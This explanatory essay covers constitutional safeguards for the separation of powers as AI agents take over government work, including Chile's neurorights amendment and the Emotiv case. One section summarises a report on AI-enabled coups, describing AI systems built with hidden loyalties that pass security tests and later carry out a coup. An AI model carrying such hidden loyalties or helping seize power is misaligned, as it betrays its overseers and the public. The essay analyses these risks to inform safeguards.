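# Constitutional Designs for Preserving the Separation of Powers under Advanced AI

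## What separation of powers is and how constitutions protect it

The separation of powers is the division of a state's authority among different bodies, so that no one person or group can make the law, carry it out and judge disputes under it. Almost every constitution sets up three branches. The legislature, a parliament or congress, makes laws. The executive carries them out and includes the president or prime minister, the ministers, the agencies, the police and the armed forces. The judiciary, meaning the courts, settles disputes under the laws. This arrangement developed when carrying out the law took many people. AI systems can now do part of that work, so lawyers and legislators have begun to ask what a constitution should contain. Their answers include rights over personal data and brain data, rules that keep human beings in public office, legal duties on government AI, and new independent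 bodies to watch the executive.

### Separate functions and mutual checks

The best-known statement of the danger comes from the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution. Opponents complained that the draft blended the branches of government. James Madison agreed in *The Federalist 47* (1788) that the branches should be separate. He wrote that putting all three powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", whether the holders were one person or many, elected or not.

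Madison denied that liberty required branches with no control over one another. The maxim that powers should be separate came from Montesquieu, whose model was Britain. The British king could veto any law and appointed the judges, though he could not make laws alone or act as a judge himself. Madison concluded that the maxim only forbids whoever holds the whole of one power from also holding the whole of another. He then reviewed the American state constitutions and found none that kept the branches entirely apart. Virginia's declared them "separate and distinct", yet the state's legislature chose the governor and filled the principal executive and judicial offices.

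"Separation of powers" refers to two different ideas. Separation of functions assigns different jobs to different branches, while checks and balances give each branch some power to obstruct the others. A president's veto is a check, but it also departs from strict separation because it gives the executive a share in making law.

Madison thought the states had separated powers on paper but done too little to maintain the separation in practice. In *The Federalist 51*, he argued that the people who run each branch need both the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He therefore wanted members of each branch to have as little say as possible over appointments and salaries in the others. He also thought the defence must match the danger. He considered the legislature the strongest branch in a republic, so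 he favoured splitting it into two houses and strengthening the executive against it.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that, without deliberate countermeasures, AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of the legislature and the courts. It also describes a Congress driven more by partisanship than by a shared defence of its own powers. Madison's mechanism relies on each branch's members wanting to defend its powers. If the paper is right on both points, members of Congress will have too little motive to do so as the executive grows stronger.

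The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), divides the separation of powers into six prohibitions, though lawyers usually speak of it as a single principle. The legislature may not execute the law or judge cases, the executive may not make law or judge cases, and the courts may not make or execute law. The Massachusetts constitution that Madison quoted contains the same six prohibitions. Sunstein separates them because each needs its own justification. Keeping the legislature out of enforcement means that nobody faces prosecution unless one branch has made the act a crime and another has chosen to pursue it. Keeping the executive out of judging stops officials from ruling on the legality of their own conduct. Judges should not legislate because voters cannot hold them to account and because courts are poorly equipped to gather the information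 lawmakers need.

Sunstein thinks the ban on lawmaking by the executive might come first among the six. An executive generally needs a statute authorising it to act, which he calls a permission slip, before it can act against citizens. He presents all six as bets about how institutions tend to behave, and for most of them he describes conditions that would make the bet a bad one. A lazy or corrupt executive can leave good laws unenforced. A deadlocked legislature makes government by decree look attractive, though Sunstein points to Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which transferred the legislature's powers to Hitler's government. American practice already relaxes the rules a good deal, since agencies decide individual disputes every day under court supervision and issue binding regulations where Congress has authorised them to.

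Sunstein leaves parliamentary systems aside, and the six propositions fit them less well. In Canada, for instance, a government must keep the support of a majority in the House of Commons, so a prime minister with a disciplined party usually controls both the executive and the votes that make law. Checking the government then depends more on the courts and on any independent bodies the constitution provides.

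### Constitutions, statutes and judicial review

A statute is an ordinary law that a legislature can usually pass by a simple majority and later repeal the same way. A constitution stands above statutes. *What is a Constitution* (Bulmer, 2017) gives a working definition of a constitution as a law that binds everyone in the state, including lawmakers; deals with the institutions of government, political principles and the rights of citizens; enjoys wide public legitimacy; is harder to change than ordinary law; and meets minimum standards of democracy and human rights. Bulmer compares political life without such a law to a football match in which the team with the ball may rewrite the rules and appoint its own referee.

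Entrenchment means making a constitutional rule harder to change than an ordinary law. The entry on *Constitutionalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an imaginary ruler, Regina, who holds every power of the state except the power to legislate on religion. It is doubtful that this exception limits her at all if she can remove it whenever she likes, but it plainly does if two thirds of her subjects must first vote for the removal. Amending a real constitution may require a larger majority in the legislature, a referendum, a special assembly or the consent of the regions in a federation, and some constitutions exempt a few provisions from ordinary amendment altogether.

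Regina could also get around the constitution by interpreting it in her favor. She could order all shops to close on Sundays and argue that the law concerns rest, not worship. Others would disagree, but if Regina is also the judge, her interpretation prevails. Judicial review takes that decision away from her by giving courts the power to decide whether a law or official act conforms to the constitution, and to deny it effect if it does not. The US Supreme Court asserted this power over statutes in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, and most countries have since adopted some version of it.

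Some countries do not rely on courts to keep the legislature within constitutional limits. New Zealand's courts may not strike down legislation for exceeding such limits. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes guides to constitution-writing, describes the constitutions of Switzerland and the Netherlands as "political", meaning that the legislature has the main responsibility for interpreting and upholding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that parliaments on the British model typically respect their own limits without a court to make them. One restraint is convention, a settled rule of political practice that no court will enforce. By convention, for example, the British monarch does not refuse assent to a bill that both houses have passed.

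Courts also check whether the executive has the authority to do what it does. In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and claimed the power to impose tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the statute gave him no such power, as Hickey (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*. In *The Supreme Court Draws the Line at Trump’s Tariffs*, Rice explains the constitutional question behind the statutory one: the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the president had no authorization to use it.

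### Amendment and reinterpretation

A constitution can change by formal amendment or by reinterpretation. In a formal amendment, the bodies that the constitution designates change its text by a prescribed procedure. In reinterpretation, judges give the existing text a different effect.

A recent American case shows how much can depend on constitutional interpretation alone. Article II of the US Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the president but contains no clause on whether the president may dismiss the heads of agencies. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator of business, from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed two members in March 2025 without alleging any of these, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's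 priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court sided with him by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Its reasoning follows the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control all executive power, usually including the power to dismiss officials.

The majority said that the 1935 decision had departed from a design the First Congress confirmed in 1789, and that they were returning to it. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitutional Convention never debated the removal of officials, and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice. Whichever side is right about the history, the practical effect is large. The Congressional Research Service (2026) concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar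 commissions at will. The president still cannot remove the governors of the central bank at will, because the Court upheld their protection in a separate case on the same day.

Congress cannot restore the old protections by statute, since the Court has held that the Constitution forbids them. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can still shape the agencies in other ways, such as taking back powers it had delegated or requiring more than a bare majority of a commission before the commission acts. Drafters of a constitutional provision on AI face the same uncertainty about how courts will later read it, and probably more, because courts have no long history of interpreting terms such as "decision" or "automated".

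### Four kinds of provision

Constitutional provisions do different jobs, and proposals about AI are easier to compare once the jobs are distinct.

| Kind of provision | What it does | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Gives a person a claim against the state | Freedom from arbitrary arrest |
| Structural rule | Assigns a power to a branch or office, or withholds it | Only Congress may levy taxes |
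| Amendment rule | Governs how the constitution itself may change | A two-thirds vote or a referendum |
| Institutional provision | Creates a body and defines its task | An electoral commission or an ombudsman |

These categories overlap. A clause that sets up an electoral commission, for example, normally gives it powers too, and so contains a structural rule. But the differences matter in practice. A right does little for people who never learn that the state has violated it, and O'Keefe and colleagues list among their open questions whether citizens have the means to discover that a government used AI against them. A standing body can investigate without waiting for a complaint, provided that the executive neither appoints its members nor controls its budget.

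### AI agents and the donor audit

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through many steps on its own, using software much as a person would. By late 2026 the strongest agents work alone or in large teams, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much government office work also proceeds in steps, such as finding records, comparing them, applying a rule and drafting a letter. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the US executive branch. They expect that it will, though they also expect government to keep lagging behind private firms. AI companies aim to build agents that match a human expert at any computer-based task. Such agents could take over much of what civil servants do, and by default they would have none of a civil servant's reasons to refuse an order.

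Suppose a president orders an agency to audit every donor to the opposition parties. The agency already has a general statutory power to audit. Human auditors would take months to do the job, and many employees would have to handle it. With AI agents, the agency can match the donor lists to its files, find every discrepancy and send every demand within a day.

On its face this order breaks none of Sunstein's six rules. The executive is carrying out a law, the legislature has given its permission, and a donor can still challenge the agency's findings in court. The abuse is in the choice of targets, which outsiders may not be able to see. They also have little time to look, because the audit is over by the evening. The Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled on the tariffs in the year after the president declared his emergencies. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that action at this speed may leave courts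 no chance to halt it. Injured citizens would then have only remedies after the fact, which are harder to win and may not repair the damage. For example, a donor who wins in court two years later will still have received the agency's letter before the election.

Each kind of provision would affect the donor audit differently. A right to political association would give the donor grounds to sue. A structural rule could prohibit bulk audits until a judge had approved the selection of targets. An institutional provision could create a body with access to the agency's records of how it chose those targets. The amendment rule determines whether the president's majority could repeal all three protections in the week before the order goes out.

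## Why an executive that needs fewer people may be harder to check

The donor audit has a precedent in Richard Nixon's White House, which kept a list of political enemies and wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit them. The heads of the Treasury and the IRS refused, even though Nixon could have fired them because no statute protected either post. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), a legal commentary, attributes their refusal to their belief that they had their own duty to carry out the law faithfully, and to the IRS's strong norm of independence.

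Their refusal is an example of bureaucratic friction: the delay, dissent, refusal and disclosure that arise because orders pass through many human officials. The fear that AI will unbalance the branches of government rests on an argument about friction with four premises:

1. A president or prime minister can act only through large numbers of other people.
2. Those people can refuse an order, delay it, leak it or testify about it later.
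3. AI agents could do much of their work, and would obey whoever controls them.
4. Existing law does not require the agents to behave otherwise.

If all four hold, legislatures and courts can no longer rely on officials to reveal what the executive is doing, or on the slowness of official work to give them time to respond. No constitution lists either of these supports among the powers of legislatures or courts.

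### The people between an order and its effect

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, that presidents depend on other people to carry out their orders. The US president oversees nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, quotes the remark and concludes that the real limit on presidential power has always been practical. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, notes that career staff can drag their feet or misread guidance, and that often they do not know what the president wants. The judges who favour presidential control start from the same premise. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court repeated its own remark from 1926 that no president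 can execute the laws "alone and unaided".

The second premise is true of some officials some of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues list the reasons an American official has to resist: the law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge those who went along, and officials have their own moral and political commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues also credit conscientious insiders with exposing the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

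But the need for human cooperation protects people only when some officials think an order is wrong. American soldiers committed the killings at My Lai, and American guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib. In both cases the human check worked only afterwards, when people disclosed the abuse. The check did not work at all when officials and soldiers openly interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy.

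Disclosure is a stronger check than refusal, because it can still work when nearly everyone obeys, while a manager can pass a reluctant auditor's files to someone more willing. Suppose that each person who handles an unlawful order has a one percent chance of revealing it, independently of the others. If 200 people handle the order, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Rozenshtein reports that in Project Maven, a Defense Department programme for analysing video, 20 people using AI do what once took 2,000. The same ratio would cut the 200 to two, and the chance of a leak to about 2 percent. Real officials do not act independently, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, so the 87 percent figure is probably too high, but having fewer people would still clearly make a leak less likely.

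### What changes when agents do the work

O'Keefe and colleagues expect four effects from moving government work to AI. The donor audit illustrates two of them: less resistance to orders, and action too fast for courts to stop. They also expect less of this work to become public, because engineers will build government AI to keep secrets and officials may therefore give it their most controversial work.

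The last effect is that it becomes harder to tell who is acting for the government. People can usually find out whether someone at the door is a federal officer, even now that some immigration agents wear masks. An AI system can act online without revealing whom it works for. The authors give the example of a government hacking a rival politician, who may never learn that the government did it and so has nobody to sue.

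All of this assumes that the agents are both capable and obedient. The assumption about capability has become more plausible. In December 2025, Rozenshtein discussed his lecture with the law professor Jack Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They treated agents that could work for hours or days as a future development, when existing ones managed five to fifteen minutes. A year later, the best agents often complete day-long software tasks.

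Goldsmith questioned whether AI would reliably follow a president's wishes. In September 2025 the US military struck a boat twice in its campaign against suspected drug smugglers from Venezuela, and Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith asked whether a model trained on the president's statements could have predicted that. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved the second strike, but conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. His main answer was that AI need not be a perfect agent and only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than human officials do now. He expects the greatest difference on minor matters that no political appointee is watching. An order like the donor audit is even easier to follow, because the president's wishes are plain and the system only has to carry them out without objecting.

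The fourth premise holds up fairly well for the US federal government. DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, observes in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. He also finds some firmer limits. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and surveillance, a records statute may require the White House to keep what a model produces, and Congress can attach conditions to funding. Other existing law still applies too, so an audit that would be illegal if a person conducted it is also illegal if software does. But the law places no general duty on the AI system itself to refuse illegal instructions, which proposals for law-following AI would add.

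### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Rozenshtein's lecture describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four widen what a president can do: emergency powers, perfect enforcement, information dominance and secret national security systems. The fifth tightens the president's control over how the executive branch acts.

Emergency powers come partly from the Constitution and partly from statutes, and more than 40 national emergencies remain in force. Courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, so the main limit was that emergencies ended. Rozenshtein expects AI to give hostile states so many means of attack that the threat never recedes. Surveillance that the government set up during a 48-hour cyberattack would then stay in place for the next one. In October 2025 he cited Trump's tariffs as a current use of emergency power and said that courts defer almost automatically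 when a president invokes national security. Four months later the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs, which weakens this part of his case, though judges may well be more willing to rule against a president over import duties than during an attack.

Agencies have never had enough staff to pursue every violation, so they choose which to pursue, and courts presume that they may not review a decision to leave a case alone. The law has depended on this shortage, and perfect enforcement would end it. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts proceedings against each of them. Punishment would then exceed what legislators intended when they set the penalties. A $1,000 fine that reaches one offender in a hundred costs the average offender $10, while full enforcement raises the average to $1,000. He grants that a machine that treats identical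 cases identically could be fairer than human officials. But a president could still decide which laws to enforce fully and which to enforce as haphazardly as before.

Information dominance depends on a gap in American free speech law. The First Amendment does not restrict what the government itself says, or how much. In the past, the government could say only as much as its staff and budget allowed. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a presidential scandal breaks in 2027, and two neighbours in Ohio receive different government messages about the same congressional investigation, each written to fit the reader's worries.

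On national security, he borrows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box". The inner box is an AI system whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain, and the outer one is official secrecy. He imagines an American military system that detects an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables the attacker's air defences within three minutes. A military officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and the leaders of Congress later that day from the news. Congress has lost its check in this scenario, but the president did not control the operation either. A more powerful executive branch therefore does not necessarily mean a more powerful president.

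The fifth mechanism would supply that control. Rozenshtein describes a language model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to clear their memos and decisions with it. To keep the model accurate, White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its recent decisions and feed the president's corrections back into it. A president today can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 issues, and the model would produce a presidential opinion on everything else, even the labelling of organic food. The argument does not depend on replacing human officials, who could keep their jobs. But they would lose the discretion to settle matters quietly at their own level, and similar software could search their emails for signs of dissent.

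DiNapoli thinks information flowing from the agencies to the president would shift power more than instructions flowing the other way. He expects a single model in the Oval Office to advise the president directly, drawing on separate agents for defence, the Treasury and other departments. A White House could build systems for both.

Goldsmith questioned how far such control would go. He argued that deliberation among departments brings up facts the president did not have, and that a sensible president might prefer models trained on an expert defence secretary to models trained on himself. He also doubted that the US government was competent to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted much of this but held that even models trained on trusted subordinates would tighten presidential control. His lecture had predicted a structural transformation of the presidency, but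 with Goldsmith he made the smaller claim that an executive even 10 percent more powerful would be a very big deal, given how weak Congress already is. That claim is much easier to believe and is enough to justify looking at safeguards.

### From weaker checks to a seizure of power

People who seize a state have always needed others to fight for them and to run the government afterwards. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI that is broadly more capable than people could remove that need entirely.

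Heads of state or military commanders could replace personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on. Military robots with such loyalties, for example, might pass every security test and later carry out a coup for the people who built them. A few people in a company or a government could also keep exclusive access to systems that far surpass everyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and use that lead to gather power until they could stage a coup.

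Replacing soldiers with loyal machines applies the third premise to the armed forces. The four premises leave out the danger of hidden loyalties, which is that the agents might obey someone other than the president. A constitution that restrained only the executive would not address this danger. These routes also require more capable technology than Rozenshtein's mechanisms do, since a coup may require machines that can hold territory as well as software that can do office work.

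The report's safeguards are mostly policies for AI companies and governments, and it does not draft constitutional amendments. Companies should enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several stakeholders. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Some of these policies could quite easily be made into constitutional rules. For example, a clause could forbid the armed forces to depend on a single supplier, or guarantee the legislature and the courts access to systems as capable as the executive's.

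### The case for a unified executive

The argument so far treats friction as a protection, but defenders of the unitary executive theory see much of it as a failure of democracy. As Bernstein and Rodriguez (2023) summarise it, the theory calls for a structure in which orders flow down from the top and officials at every level know and carry out the president's preferences.

The majority in *Slaughter* gave the historical case for presidential control of the executive branch. After independence, most American states had governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and the framers of the Constitution had seen how badly that worked. Alexander Hamilton argued that dividing executive power among several people hides faults and destroys responsibility, while with one president the public knows whom to blame. Madison described a chain in which the lowest officers depend on the president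 and the president depends on the community. The majority added that independence from the president does not make officials neutral experts, and that they often end up taking direction from Congress.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal workforce, makes the practical case. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) says that a president must be able to carry out the programme voters endorsed without resistance from unelected officials. E&E News' *Trump team* reports that OPM's example is the Environmental Protection Agency under Ronald Reagan, where career staff moved policy against the president's goals. OPM's *I am a stalwart and I want my reward* concedes that most civil servants execute the law faithfully, but says that some deliberately delay a president's policies because they expect no consequences.

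The objection is serious. An official who delays a lawful policy she dislikes is using the same power as one who delays an unlawful audit, and voters chose neither official. Because nobody has to defend such delays in public, they can also outlast an election, which a veto or court ruling usually does not.

Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why anyone would speak of dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI is constrained by law. Rozenshtein answered that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the law will constrain the AI, and that Congress may lack the power or the will to require it. He suggested that supporters of any president imagine the same tools in the hands of the other party. He said the disagreement is also about democracy itself. People who think the popular will is expressed through the president alone should welcome a perfectly responsive bureaucracy, but those who think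 it emerges from the president, Congress and a professional civil service together should not.

Rosenblum and Hills (2026), in *Presidential Administration After Arthrex*, suggest a middle position. They separate cases where a president may direct officials to achieve policy goals from cases where the law may limit the president to supervising good administration. Setting tax policy would presumably fall in the first category and choosing which taxpayers to audit in the second. Judges would still have to decide which category harder cases belong to.

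AI also complicates the defenders' case for a single executive, which rests on the public knowing whom to blame. If a model trained on the president's statements denied thousands of permits on a subject he had never considered, he would be formally responsible but could say that the model had misread his wishes. Trump disowned the second boat strike even though people, rather than a model, had ordered it.

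### AI for legislatures and courts

Congress and the courts could use the same technology. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help legislators negotiate and draft a bill quickly once an abuse comes to light. They also ask whether engineers could design the executive's own systems to send committees real-time reports, answer subpoenas automatically and comply with court orders. If an agency sent out 10,000 audit demands in a day, a court could use AI to sort the resulting challenges and see that most came from donors to one party. Cheap legal advice from AI would help the donors bring those challenges.

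O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI to help the executive more than the other branches, which could upset the balance between them. The executive does far more work, so it has more uses for AI, and it acts under one leader while Congress has to assemble a majority. They suggest that the other branches, especially the courts, may therefore need better AI sooner. The executive also holds the records that Congress needs to oversee it. AI can help a committee read a million documents, but not those an agency refuses to hand over, and Rozenshtein points out that a president can veto a law that would compel disclosure. Better AI also doesn't give legislators of the president's own party a reason to use it against him.

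### How far governments have gone

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is almost all American, and it documents the adoption of AI much better than the replacement of staff. In April 2025 the White House budget office told every agency to speed up its use of AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the government's inventory for April 2026 listed 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilot. That count does not show how many people any of the uses replaced. Project Maven's hundredfold saving is the most striking figure on staffing, but it compares the team's size with the number of people the work would once have required and does not count officials who lost their jobs.

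The best-known attempt to manage federal staff with AI seems to have been half-finished. In January 2025 the administration emailed employees an offer of deferred resignation as an alternative to new working conditions. Rozenshtein said in a lecture that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting unit, used Meta's AI model Llama 2 to classify the replies. He said it later used AI to judge from weekly reports whether employees' work was essential. Because anyone can run a copy of Llama, Meta could not have refused to take part. Rozenshtein was more cautious when he spoke to Goldsmith two months later. He relied on press reports, did not know how far DOGE had got, and called it largely a shambles.

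Meanwhile the administration has used ordinary legal means to make it harder for officials to resist orders. Its February 2026 rule lets the president move career officials who influence policy into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that these officials lose the usual rights to notice of dismissal and to appeal to an independent board. About 94 percent of some 40,500 public comments opposed the rule. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reports that Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, said disagreement was acceptable but refusing lawful orders was not. The rule also makes each agency investigate retaliation against its own whistleblowers, which an independent office used to do.

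On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order placing some 8,000 senior civil servants in the new category (Hsu, 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). They are less than 0.3 percent of the federal workforce but include many of the people best placed to notice an improper order and object to it. *Slaughter* may eventually expose many more to dismissal. The administrative law scholar Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them.

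## Rights over the brain and mental integrity: Chile's 2021 amendment

When officials stop refusing improper orders, the people those orders harm can still go to court if they have a right to invoke. In 2021 Chile became the first country to put in its constitution a right protecting brain activity and the information that comes from it, and its Supreme Court has since ruled on that right in one case. The sponsors drafted it with new technology in mind and were thinking more of laboratories and technology companies than of presidents, so its value against an executive has to be inferred from the text and that case.

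### Neurorights and three related ideas

Neurotechnology means devices that record or change brain activity. Some are surgical implants, such as the electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease. Others are consumer products, such as electroencephalography (EEG) headsets, which record the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp and use software to estimate stress or attention.

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect brain activity, brain data and mental integrity. The best-known list comes from Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who founded the Neurorights Foundation to campaign for them. *Privacy and the Rise of “Neurorights” in Latin America*, by Do, Badillo and colleagues, summarises his five rights: brain data should stay private, neurotechnology should not alter a person's sense of self, people should keep control of their own decisions,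 everyone should have access to devices that enhance the mind, and the algorithms used in neurotechnology should not discriminate.

Lawyers use three overlapping terms for what such rights protect. Mental privacy concerns what others may learn about a person's mind, mental integrity concerns what they may do to it, and freedom of thought concerns whether they may punish or coerce a person for what she thinks. An employer who secretly records a worker's stress levels through a headset invades her mental privacy. If the headset also stimulates her brain without her consent to keep her calm, the employer violates her mental integrity. If the employer is the state and dismisses her for her political beliefs, it violates her freedom of thought, even if it learned of those beliefs from a neighbour rather than the headset.

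### What Chile adopted

Yuste met Senator Guido Girardi in January 2019 to explore a constitutional amendment, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Chile*. Girardi, a physician, led the Senate's committee on the future. He and four other senators introduced the amendment in October 2020.

The original plan was to add all five of Yuste's rights. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, by three legal scholars who oppose the reform (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), reports that legislators had trouble defining words such as "mind" and "thoughts" and settled for a much narrower text. The amendment added two sentences to the end of Article 19 No. 1, which already guaranteed life and physical and mental integrity. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect their life and physical and mental integrity. The second requires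 the legislature to regulate how technology may be used on people, and to protect especially "brain activity, as well as the information derived from it".

The Senate approved the amendment in principle by 37 votes to none and in detail by 39 to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved it by 143 to none with one abstention. It became law in October 2021. Belisario and colleagues find the lack of opposition worrying because they think it hid the absence of any real debate.

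The amendment leaves most practical questions to legislation. It does not define brain activity, name a regulator or set penalties. The same senators introduced a companion bill to fill these gaps, with rules on consent and penalties for breaking them. The bill passed the Senate and then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. Belisario and colleagues thought it unlikely to move again, but according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, a Chamber committee took it up again in April 2026 and scheduled a session with experts, including Yuste. The bill was still in committee five and a half years after its introduction.

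Both clinicians and lawyers have criticised the bill. Legislators wanted to stop companies from exploiting brain data, but the bill could restrict doctors instead. Its definition of neurotechnology is so wide that it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of patients under anaesthetic. It would also require explicit consent before any intervention, and a patient having a stroke cannot give it. Belisario and colleagues add that the bill would keep brain-computer interfaces from patients who cannot consent, some of whom have no other way to communicate.

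### Girardi v. Emotiv

Context's *Hands off my brainwaves* reports that Girardi bought an EEG headset to test the clause himself. The device, a wireless headband called Insight made by the San Francisco company Emotiv, reached his home on 21 March 2022. To record his brain activity, he had to open an account on Emotiv's cloud and accept the company's terms, then accept terms again when he linked the headset to the account. He used the free licence, which did not let him export his recordings, and Emotiv kept them on its servers.

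He then brought a protection action, an emergency claim under Article 20 of the constitution. A person may bring one before a court of appeals, or have someone else bring it on their behalf, if an unlawful or arbitrary act has violated or threatens any of the rights the article lists. Girardi relied on his rights to physical and mental integrity, private life, freedom of conscience and property. He argued that Emotiv had exposed him to the risk that others would identify him from the recordings, hack them, sell them, or use them for surveillance or for purposes he had never approved. He also complained that the company kept brain data for research even after users closed their accounts. He asked the court to order Emotiv to delete his data, rewrite its privacy policies for Chilean users, and stop selling the headset in Chile until it had rewritten those policies.

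Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly agreed to all of this and that the risks he alleged were hypothetical. It said he could have withdrawn his consent at any time but had never asked it to delete anything. It also argued that the data it used for research were anonymous and so counted as statistics, which Chile's data-protection law does not cover.

When the Santiago Court of Appeals asked about the device, the Public Health Institute and the Ministry of Health both said that selling it required no permit. The customs service said that importing it required a certificate and that it could find none on file. The court dismissed Girardi's claim on 24 May 2023. According to Bravo (2024), the judges held that he had described risks only in the abstract, and they faulted him for complaining about terms he had accepted.

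Chile's Supreme Court reversed that judgment on 9 August 2023 (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023). The judges quoted the new clause, called it a direct mandate of protection, and cited international declarations on science and human rights. They then turned to a Chilean statute that requires prior, express, free and informed consent for research with human subjects. On this basis they rejected Emotiv's argument about anonymous data, holding that the company needed specific consent to use brain recordings for research, even if it later removed the names, and that customers do not give such consent by accepting a product's terms.

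The judges reasoned that brain activity had once been wholly private and that only doctors had dealt with it. They concluded that the competent authority must examine a device like Emotiv's Insight headset before anyone sells or uses it in Chile. They held that Emotiv had violated the rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy by selling the headset without that examination and without all the relevant authorisations.

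The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset. It also told the health institute and the customs service to evaluate the device and make sure its sale, use and handling of data complied with the law. It did not order the company to rewrite its privacy policies. Emotiv told Context it would promptly delete the account and the data, and that it had stopped selling in Chile until it could show that it complied with Chilean law.

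### How much the new clause contributed

Most of the judgment's reasoning would hold without the 2021 clause, although the clause appears early in the text and newspapers presented the case as the first victory for neurorights. The rule on research consent comes from a 2006 statute, and the missing customs certificate was unrelated to the brain. Article 19 of the constitution already protected mental integrity in No. 1 and private life and personal data in No. 4.

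Belisario and colleagues argue that the court should have treated the dispute as an ordinary data-protection case, in which a person has a right to have his data deleted. The judges never decided whether brain recordings are personal data, which is the question that matters most for other users. Spichak (2025) reports in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* that two Chilean law professors, Danielle Zaror and Pablo Contreras, go further and call the neurorights clause irrelevant to the case.

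The clause could fill a gap in data-protection law, which generally covers only information about an identifiable person. That is why Emotiv insisted that its research data were anonymous. The clause refers to information derived from brain activity, whether or not anyone can tell whose brain it was. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, who support neurorights, doubt in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that such data stay anonymous for long, since better technology may let a company identify people from old recordings. But the judges answered Emotiv's argument with the research statute instead of the clause. The clause probably made them readier to treat brain data as special and to demand official scrutiny of the headset, but it is hard to name an order that depended on it.

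### What happened afterwards

The health institute, the authority best placed to examine the headset, did so as the court had asked and in 2024 reached much the same conclusion as before. According to Stanford Law School, the institute considered the manufacturer's intended use. Emotiv sold Insight for research and personal use and did not claim that it could diagnose or treat anyone, so the institute concluded that Insight was not a medical device and fell outside its ordinary powers. A statute could give an authority the job of examining such headsets, but the bill that would do so is still before the Chamber.

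Bravo thinks the court caused this difficulty by overriding the agencies. In his view, it treated a product much like a smartwatch that records a pulse as an instrument of biomedical research, without showing where the experts had erred. He thinks judges should identify an agency's error, annul its decision and send the question back. He also objects that an emergency action about one man's rights is a poor way to rewrite the rules for a whole market. The court's order left the evaluation to the agencies, but Bravo calls that deference only apparent.

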